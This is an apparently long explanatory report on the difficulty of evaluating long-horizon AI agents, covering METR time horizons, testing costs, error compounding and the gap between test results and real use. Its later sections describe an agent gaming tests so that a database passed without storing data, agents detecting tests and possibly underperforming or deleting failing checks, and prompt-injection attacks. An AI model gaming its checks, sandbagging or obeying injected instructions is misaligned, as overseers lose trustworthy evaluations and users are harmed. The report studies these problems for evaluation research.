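The finding matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose 50% horizons fell between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, but the flat stretch still affects their horizons at higher success rates. GPT-5's horizons of 25 minutes at 80% success and nine minutes at 90% both fall inside it, so a small change in how often the model succeeds could change either horizon substantially.

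Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also scored each model's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast agents are improving at this kind of work, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

### What the new suite found

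In January, Cotra's median forecast was that agents would reach a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. After Opus 4.6, she no longer found it plausible that they would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by then. In March, she doubted that METR could build new tasks of the same kind fast enough to measure the best agents through the end of the year.

METR published its longer tasks on November 20. The title of the update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says some of the new tasks are also more open-ended. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

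That fits the earlier figures. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra was out by September. Seven months of growth at a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the horizon to about 46 hours, close to a 40-hour week. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, so the agreement is weak evidence for either number, but it gives no sign that progress slowed while the old suite was out of date.

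METR's recent suites came roughly ten months apart. If the best horizon is now 40 hours, the new suite will need to measure tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work for one person, to last that long. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising in the same way with the time a human needs on such long tasks. If the relationship flattens again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a horizon could jump from one week to several with little change in the agent.

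The update also tested work that calls for judgment, and models did less well on it. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they did poorly at designing new evaluations. These are only two kinds of task, but the way developers train models gives good reason to expect the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and maths.

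METR's original suite has the same bias, because its tasks had to be ones a program could score. Its horizons therefore describe the kind of work that agents are trained to do most effectively. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of automatic tests. The gap may be larger still on the companies' own research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's measure at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

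Agents can also do far better than their horizons suggest. Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. These tasks were specified very precisely, so an agent could check its own progress, though the results were still imperfect. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure may not work at all. On video-understanding tasks, METR found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and how often models succeed, so a longer horizon there would be little help in predicting which tasks an agent could do.

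## Why are long tasks slow, costly and noisy to test?

Longer tasks make almost every part of a test more expensive. People work for weeks to establish how long the tasks take humans, each agent run uses more tokens, and staff have more to read afterwards. Testers can therefore afford fewer runs, so chance affects the result more.

### Timing people on month-long tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which measures AI ability by how long tasks take humans, so someone has to time humans doing them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. One attempt at a 160-hour task therefore costs at least $8,000, and the usual four attempts cost at least $32,000. A test suite may need tasks of about 270 hours to remain useful until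 its replacement is ready. At the same rate, four attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $1.6 million.

Recruitment may be a bigger problem than money. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on a task lasting several weeks, since they might have to quit their jobs. Those who do start may not finish. According to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR plays down its data on how often people succeed because the participants had little incentive to complete long tasks. If an expert gives up after three days, the tester can't easily tell whether the task was too hard or the pay too low.

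In January, METR relied on estimates of the human times for most of its longest tasks, but timing more people on the same tasks might not help much. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by only 14%. The number of hard tasks seems to matter more. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore probably time fewer people on more tasks, although this would not correct an error shared by all the human times.

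### How many tokens an agent may use

Agents work faster than people, but they also use more tokens on longer tasks. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens needed rises roughly as the time a person would take to the power of 0.7 to 1, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

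Stopping every run at the same number of tokens cuts off the longest tasks first and makes the agent look less able than it is. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models had an 80% horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the company Irregular, also found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

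The token budget also affects the measured speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget. A 60% steeper trend would shorten that to about 2.9 months, so a test suite with room for three doublings would last less than nine months instead of fourteen.

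More tokens help more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, with five runs per task under each of two conditions. It raised the token budgets well above the usual ones and let the models submit unlimited answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
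|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (12 hard maths problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the token budgets were already large and less than doubled. Extra tokens more clearly made no difference on HealthBench, where the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

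These scores are also generous because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer at any point in a run, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing the model to resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked. Someone asking a question they can't answer themselves can't give the model this feedback.

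METR (2026) suggests reporting a plain score when extra spending barely changes it, and otherwise using a measure that takes spending into account. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish the whole curve of success against tokens. One set of runs at the largest budget is enough to draw it, because the tester can look back at what each run had achieved after one million tokens, two million and so on. But those runs are expensive. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, which adds up to as many as about 27 billion tokens for one model.

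### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability s regardless of what happened before, and any failed step ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then s^n.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Agents that look alike on short tests can perform very differently on long tasks. On a ten-step task, an agent that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time finishes 99% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 99.99% of the time finishes 99.9% of the time. A tester would need many hundreds of runs to tell them apart reliably. On a 1,000-step task, the first agent finishes 37% of the time and the second 90%. This makes it risky to test the pieces of a long task separately and multiply their success rates.

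The model is also wrong because agents can notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance that a step makes the task fail is e × (1 − r). An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs none would almost never finish a 1,000-step task. If it repaired 99% of its mistakes, it would finish about 90% of the time, as often as an agent that makes a mistake on one step in 10,000 and repairs none.

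*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery directly. Seven leading models each tried 36 research and engineering tasks three times, all in the same scaffold, for a total of 756 runs. The tasks included speeding up a program and improving a small AI model, and the models had between 2 and 12 hours for each. A program scored the work from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a deliberately poor starting version and an expert's solution.

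GPT-5.5's final results kept, on average, 96% of the best score it had reached in a run, even though about 13% of its rounds of changes began a drop in the score. It went through about ten rounds per run, so if drops were independent and each one were fatal, only about 23% of its runs would have survived. Conditions for recovery were good because the agents could measure each new version and had instructions to save their work after every round, so they could return to an earlier one. Agents can't reverse some other actions this way, such as sending an email to the wrong customer.

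Some mistakes persist because the agent remembers a wrong conclusion. On a task that involved programming a graphics chip, DeepSeek's model tried the better algorithm once, measured it as slow and gave up on it. Li and colleagues then continued the run twice from the same code, once with the agent's memory intact and once with it erased. The agent with its memory stayed with the weaker algorithm, while the one without it tried the better algorithm again, got it working and overtook the other. Memory usually helped the models, but remembering one bad measurement can affect the rest of a run.

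### Does success fall faster than the simple model predicts?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks were spread evenly over four lengths, from under five minutes of estimated human time to over two hours. Each model tried each task three times in each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 runs were completed. In the simpler scaffold, average success was 76% on the shortest tasks and 60%, 51% and 52% on the three longer groups, in order of length. The other scaffold let agents keep notes, but on the two longest groups it lowered partial-credit scores for six models and made little difference for the other four.

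Khanal and colleagues tested the independent-step model by treating a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four short tasks in a row. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so if the steps were independent it would have succeeded on 33% of the long ones, but it succeeded on 22%. The researchers conclude that errors persist, so success falls faster than it would if errors were independent.

Their own results give little support for this. Eight of the ten models did better on the long tasks than the same rule predicts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, was predicted to succeed on about 30% of them but succeeded on 63%. Persistence does harm by preventing recovery, so it can't do extra harm in a calculation that already treats the first mistake as fatal. For the same total number of mistakes, bunching them together leaves more runs with none.

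The number of steps in a task may explain the drop in agents' scores on longer tasks better than the time the task takes a person. According to Khanal and colleagues, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of similar length needs 15 to 25. With partial credit, average scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

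### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test of customer-service agents in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but on all eight of eight attempts for only 25% of tasks. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded all eight times on 2% of tasks. The observed 25% is much higher because the chance of success varied from task to task, as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks.

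Li and colleagues found that the seven models differed more in consistency than in their best work. Average scores ranged from 0.502 to 0.739, a gap of 0.237, but the gap shrank to 0.122 when only the best of each model's three runs counted. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.587, but its best runs averaged 0.729, close to those of much higher-ranked models. On the graphics-chip tasks, Opus 4.7 had the highest average and GPT-5.5 had the highest peak scores.

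A best-of-three score, like pass@k, is relevant to users who can discard bad attempts. Best scores tend to rise with the number of attempts, so comparing one model's best of three with another's best of ten would be unfair.

The scaffold affected consistency too. Kimi's average score rose by 0.055 when Li and colleagues moved it from Claude Code to Moonshot's own scaffold. For the three models they tried in more than one scaffold, best-of-three scores changed by at most 0.035. A tester who runs each task once could easily mistake a less suitable scaffold for a weaker model.

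Three runs are still very few for judging reliability on one task. An agent with an 80% chance of success passes all three about half the time, and one with a 50% chance does so one time in eight. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 runs. In the study by Li and colleagues, Opus 4.7 cost an average of about $90 per run, before any discount for reused text. At that price, 96 runs of one task would cost about $8,600. DeepSeek's model cost about $4 per run. The whole evaluation, including the experiments with memory and scaffolds, cost about $100,000 in model use.

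Khanal and colleagues estimate that their 23,392 runs cost only $80 to $120, or about half a cent each. They used cheap open models and capped each run's input at 120,000 tokens. Repeating runs is affordable under those conditions, but the results are weak evidence about the strongest models on tasks that need tens of millions of tokens.

Repeated runs can also produce statistics that look more informative than they are. Khanal and colleagues report that the strongest models' results are about 2.5 times as variable on long tasks as on short ones, but most of that increase follows from the change in success rates alone. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it rises as p falls towards 50%. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83.2% on the two longer ones, which by itself multiplies the variance by 2.2.

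Their finding that short tests can mislead is stronger. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B had almost equal success rates on the shortest tasks, 74.7% and 75.8%, but on the longest tasks Llama succeeded 54.5% of the time and Qwen 34.3%.

### Ruling out rare failures

A business may accept an agent that fails to finish one job in five, but not one that deletes its customer records even one time in a thousand. Suppose the true rate of such failures is q. The chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

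(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This estimate uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of runs. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Showing that the failure rate is below a lower limit takes far more runs.

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Agent-hours at 8 hours each | Cost at $90 each |
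|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,400 | $27,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 24,000 | $270,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 240,000 | $2.7 million |

One agent running nonstop would need about 27 years to complete 240,000 hours of test runs. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 250 failures a day for Muse if each daily user gave it one task. If the agent failed once during the test, it would take about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to show that its failure rate is within that limit.

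The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the reviewers or programs that check the runs catch only half of the failures, the limit after a clean record doubles to 6/n, and the tester needs 60,000 runs.

The assumption of independent runs is harder to satisfy. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at the same task usually end the same way. Suppose a tester runs 300 different tasks 100 times each, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task. The 30,000 runs then contain only 300 independent observations, and the limit is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. More repetitions would not lower the limit, so the tester needs new tasks that resemble what customers will ask for.

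For these reasons, ordinary testing can't realistically show that a very rare failure won't happen in long tasks. It can still find more common failures. If an agent deletes records in 1% of runs, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once in 300 runs.

### What running agents in parallel solves

A tester with enough computers can run 1,000 agents at once and finish the 240,000 hours in ten days. This makes the test faster but no cheaper, and staff still have just as many transcripts to check.

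Running tests in parallel also can't shorten the longest task. If an agent needs five days to finish a job, the test takes at least five days, and a fault on the fourth day may mean starting again. With one such restart, the test would take up most of the two weeks that an outside tester might have between releases.

Many short attempts cannot always replace a long one. Twenty attempts of 2.5 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 50 million, but none of them can finish a task that needs 30 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only has to answer a question, and least where the agent had to build something step by step in a computer environment, because each new attempt starts from nothing. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* likewise concludes that testers will have to keep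 paying for longer individual runs.

### Environments that change during the test

Agents that use the live web may face a different test each time. Khanal and colleagues let their agents search the internet and used graders that accepted a range of answers, since prices and other facts could change between runs. They acknowledge that the web results may not be fully reproducible.

On the longer web tasks, GLM-4.5 Air succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 77% on software and 91% on documents. Khanal and colleagues suggest that the model copes badly with a changing web, but it may simply be worse at web research. Running it several times on a saved copy of the same pages would help to tell which.

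Small faults in the environment add up over a long task. If an agent must open 30 pages and each is unavailable 1% of the time, the chance that all 30 work is 74%. An agent that made no mistakes but never retried would therefore fail about a quarter of its runs. Testing on saved copies of the pages removes this noise, but it also removes the broken pages and unexpected changes that the agent will meet in real use.

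The services that run the models can also fail. In a trial run, three of the models that Khanal and colleagues used through free accounts hit their daily limits after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Two other models were unavailable throughout, and the researchers replaced all five. They argue that such outages are part of an agent's reliability, which is true for a customer who depends on the service. But a test of the model's ability should exclude outages, or the same model will score differently depending on which supplier runs it.

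### Transcripts nobody can read in full

The longer a task is, the less a pass or fail result explains. An agent may fail because it misunderstood the goal at the start or ran out of tokens near the end. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that researchers are addressing this by scoring individual steps as well as the outcome. It also warns that developers may train agents on similar step-by-step scores. If both sets of scores rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, an agent could improve on the test without getting better at the job.

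Scoring the steps means going through the transcript, which may be far too long to read. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined one run in which an agent based on Opus 4.7 had to do original machine-learning research and write a paper about it. The main agent handed work to 79 sub-agents, and together they generated about 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read it all.

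Transect is a free software package that puts the events of such a run on a timeline. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as when a person sent a message or how many tokens the agent used. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing. Reviewers can click a label to see the part of the transcript it is based on, so they can read the passages that look important and skip most of the rest.

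By Transect's own count, the agents in this run used about 10.7 million of 14.5 million tokens to write and review the paper, and only about 22,000 to devise a solution. Much of the early work went into sorting out permissions and tools, and human operators sent 57 messages during the run, mostly to help with such problems. A low score for the paper could therefore partly reflect a poor test setup. The timeline isn't enough to establish whether it does, but it gives testers a reason to fix the permissions and rerun the test.

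Pilditch and colleagues also checked the references in the agent's paper against three public databases. They could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same problem. A missing record doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but someone would have to check each one.

The labels need checking too. Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times and gave the same label every time for 82% of them. But a model can repeat the same mistake, and Opus 4.7 was judging work by another copy of itself. Only two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. Since each output could have only one label, the labelling may have missed hypotheses formed during other work.

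Pilditch and colleagues say that checking whether the labels are right would require independent labels from human experts. An expert who spent two minutes on each of the main agent's 580 outputs would need about 19 hours. That would not cover the sub-agents, which produced 89% of the tokens.

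## Do good test results predict how an agent behaves in use?

A tester can run an agent hundreds of times, read the transcripts carefully and still be wrong about what it will do for customers. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells computer scientist Ion Stoica's story of a coding agent that made a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request, roughly six times faster. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored data. The test data followed a pattern, and the agent's program used it to calculate the expected answers, so repeating the same tests would not have revealed the problem.

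### A pass without the job being done

Lorica explains the failure with two terms from Stoica and his colleagues. The requirement gap is anything people want but leave out of the written instructions. Here, nobody had written that the database must store whatever its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the conditions testers assume and those in which the program is used. ("Model" here means a picture of the surroundings, not an AI model.) In this case, users' data is often less predictable than the test values were.

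Testing with random values would have exposed this shortcut, but not a database that keeps everything in memory and loses it when the machine restarts. To catch that in testing, someone would have had to think of testing a restart. Lorica warns that a second agent reviewing the work against the same incomplete requirements may also miss the problem.

Agents are good at finding such gaps because they can keep trying until the grader accepts something. Suppose an agent solves a hard task correctly in 5% of attempts, and the grader accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. About 14% of attempts will pass, and only a third of those will be correct. If the agent can make up to 20 independent attempts and stops at the first pass, it will pass about 95% of such tasks but solve only about 32% of the tasks correctly.

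The same grader works well on easier tasks. If half of the agent's attempts are good, about 90% of those the grader passes are too. Wrong passes therefore distort results most on tasks that an agent can barely do, which testers need to find its limits.

Graders also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real faults in open-source programs, which OpenAI made by trying to remove the impossible tasks from an earlier benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, and found two major problems with the benchmark. A model that scores 80.9% fails 19.1% of the tasks. If the graders for 10% of all the tasks rejected every correct solution, those tasks would account for more than half of the failures,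 and a perfect model would score 90%.

Even when a test correctly passes an agent's work, people may not accept that work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers, who decide which changes go into a program, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of the project's conventions. Maintainers reject human programmers' work too, and an agent could revise its code after a review, so the rejected half was not necessarily useless. But a company that released every change that passed would release a lot of code that its own programmers would have sent back.

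METR found a similar drop when people judged agents' work as a whole. A modest rejection rate can shorten a time horizon considerably. If people reject a quarter of the work that passes the tests, whatever the length of the task, an agent must pass two-thirds of the time for half of its work to be acceptable. On the curve for GPT-5, that cuts the 50% horizon from 137 minutes to about 58. If people reject half of the passing work, the agent has no 50% horizon, because slightly less than half of its work is acceptable even on very short tasks.

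A flawless grader would not close the requirement gap, because someone would still have to confirm that the statement it checks is the intended one. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Lorica describes how researchers compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with the Lean version. In one place the Lean version needed a stronger assumption, so it established a weaker result. The researchers concluded only that Lean had checked a somewhat different argument, not that the written proof was wrong.

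Developers can raise a score without cheating on any run. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Training on such contests could lengthen a model's measured time horizon without improving its other work. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on none of the six, and the article suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about teaching it dangerous cyber skills. If so, a safety decision made the model look less able at long tasks in general.

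METR has since enlarged its suite, so six tasks matter less, but developers can still train agents on similar tasks. Agents will probably do better on the test tasks than in ordinary work unless the test tasks are more realistic than the training tasks.

### When the agent recognises the test

A well-graded test can still mislead if the agent detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Test tasks often contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or an implausibly easy opportunity to misbehave.

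Suppose an agent deletes a failing check in 2% of the jobs it believes are real, and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see the behaviour in 0.2% of runs, while customers will see it in 2% of jobs, assuming the agent believes their jobs are real. Testers would almost certainly see the behaviour in 300 runs that the agent believed were real, but they have a 55% chance of missing it in 300 ordinary test runs. Running more tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the rate customers see.

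Testers can search an agent's reasoning for remarks that a task looks like a test, but this finds only the suspicions that the agent writes down. Comparing runs with and without such remarks also gives only weak evidence of whether suspicion changes the agent's behaviour, because the tests it recognises are probably the most artificial ones, and it might behave differently on those even if it didn't recognise them.

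A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes only whether the agent believes it is real. Testers can tell one group of agents that the job is real and another that it is a test, or remove the artificial details from half of the runs. If agents misbehave more often when they believe the job is real, ordinary tests understate the risk. If the rate of misbehaviour stays the same, testers still need to check that the experiment changed what the agents believed.

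Recognising a test can't give an agent new skills, but it can lead the agent to hide some. This matters most where a low score is a reason to release the model, as in tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning had a similar purpose.

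An agent can also mistake real work for a test. If it believes a customer's files are fake, it may take less care with them. A pre-release test would reveal this only if it included real work that the agent could mistake for a test.

### Different tasks and longer runs

Even when an agent passes a good test without cheating, the result is evidence mainly about the kind of task tested. In a January note, METR (2026) reports that time horizons in maths are fairly similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. GPT-5 has a software horizon of 137 minutes, so its horizon for work that depends on reading a screen would be only about one and a half to three and a half minutes. Models have improved since then, but a company that wants an agent to operate its office software should still test it on that software.

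Predictions can fail within programming too. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours a person needs, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. The METR note doesn't explain why. If human time doesn't predict success on those jobs, a time horizon is of little use for choosing which of them to give an agent.

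Agents in use may also run for much longer than they did in tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, to which the company gave some of its staff limited access. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI says that persistence helps such a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. If the chance of an unwanted action is 0.1% per hour, a one-hour test will reveal one in about 1 of every 1,000 runs, but a hundred-hour job has almost a 10% chance of including one.

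OpenAI used the failures to build new evaluations, which is a good reason to start with a small release. But OpenAI's staff are not typical users. Someone managing a family's email or a small firm's accounts will give an agent different jobs and may notice different mistakes.

### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

The best public evidence on the gap between tests and use comes from the companies that make the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its coding agents perform on its own researchers' tasks, estimating how long each task would take a person and whether the agent finished it without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, with each rate placed at the middle of its task-length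 band on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours finished without help | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours finished without help | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 50% horizon is far below the roughly 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new tasks. But it grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while METR's measure was doubling about every four. By this standard, the tests overstated what agents could do in real work but were fairly accurate about how fast agents were improving.

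The 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less reliable, because they extrapolate from tasks of two to eight hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. The difference is still plausible, because agents became much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, which raises the 50% horizon more than the 80% one. Cotra gives a similar example from METR's suite, which had 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

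Naam argues from the 80% figures that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. For September 1, Naam puts the best model's 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare the same models. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Naam thinks this is because testers prefer tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and real work is messier.

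Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is consistent with short internal horizons. It concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, though it is automating parts of the work with humans still involved.

Naam responds to three objections. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, may be the wrong starting point. Naam estimates models' METR horizons from their ECI scores instead of measuring them directly. The objection is partly justified for the 26.7-hour figure, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it used until November.

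Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That would help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, but not those of 33 and 41. Anthropic has not published comparable internal figures, which would help settle the question. Naam says that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that its models were speeding up AI progress, but that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

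The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. METR can remove an impossible task from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent for something nobody could do. If 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could not complete more than 80% of them. If 30% of the tasks in OpenAI's October figures were impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the rest would be about 77 minutes instead of 16, which is nearly five times as long but not 33 times.

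The two measures also differ because OpenAI's success rates count only work that agents finished without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats a 25% success rate on one kind of coding as a 75% failure rate, but agents may have finished some of the remaining tasks with help. The Rundown AI reports that in OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents finished more than 70% of such tasks with or without help, compared with the 35% they finished alone. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports and the September charts left out uncertain outcomes.

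The human times may also differ. METR measures how long newcomers to a project take, so if OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who already know the code, OpenAI's horizons will look shorter.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. They may avoid tasks that agents do badly, which raises the rate, or hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which hides some of the progress. OpenAI acknowledges that such changes may have affected its figures. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and on 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. An agent with an equal mix of the two would succeed 52% of the time. If coding rose to three-quarters of its work, its success rate would fall to about 39% with no change in its ability.

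No single difference looks large enough to explain a 33-fold gap, but their effects multiply, so three differences that each accounted for a factor of three would together explain a factor of 27. METR could therefore have measured its own tasks correctly despite the gap. A manager deciding how much work to delegate should still give more weight to the internal figures, because they come from work that people needed done. Many users already delegate longer jobs than those figures would support. In May, more than 70% of the Codex users in OpenAI's sample asked for something that would take a person over an hour, and an hour is about four times the implied 80% horizon in the table.

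### What developers test before release

Developers could narrow the gap by testing agents under the conditions their customers will create. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for such tests in 157 popular open-source agent projects, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They read each project's code, settings, documents and tests. A project can appear in more than one row of this table.

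| Tests in the project | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-like exercises | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection and other deliberate attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

Ordinary software tests, such as checking that a program saves its settings, are useful because many agent failures begin as ordinary bugs. Security tests check more directly for what can go wrong with an agent. For example, the Browser Use project tests that its agent can't visit forbidden websites and that the software removes password fields from the copy of a page it gives the model.

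Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page, file or other text it will read. Dai and colleagues found 45 projects in which untrusted text might lead to a sensitive action. Only eight projects had tests for this kind of attack, so at least 37 of the 45 had none. A shopping agent tested only on web pages without hidden instructions may do very well and still obey such instructions when it encounters them in use.

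A more common problem, which Dai and colleagues found in 152 of the projects, is that agents have several ways of doing the same thing. Even if a developer confirms that the file-reading tool blocks access to the payroll file, the agent may still be able to read it by running a command or using a plug-in that the customer added later. In 123 projects, an action that the software checks in one mode might be available in another, such as an automatic mode. A test in the mode that requires approval is then weak evidence about what happens after the user turns approval off, as experienced users of Claude Code often do.

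Dai and colleagues call these situations candidates for review and do not claim that each one is a real vulnerability. They also did not check whether the tests and safeguards they recorded worked. Some developers may test in private, which would make the shares in the table too low. But these are popular projects, and obscure ones may well test less.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports on an unrelated survey, also of 157 organizations. Half said that in the past year they had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer. A quarter said this had happened more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint, from 29%, was that it matched real outcomes poorly.

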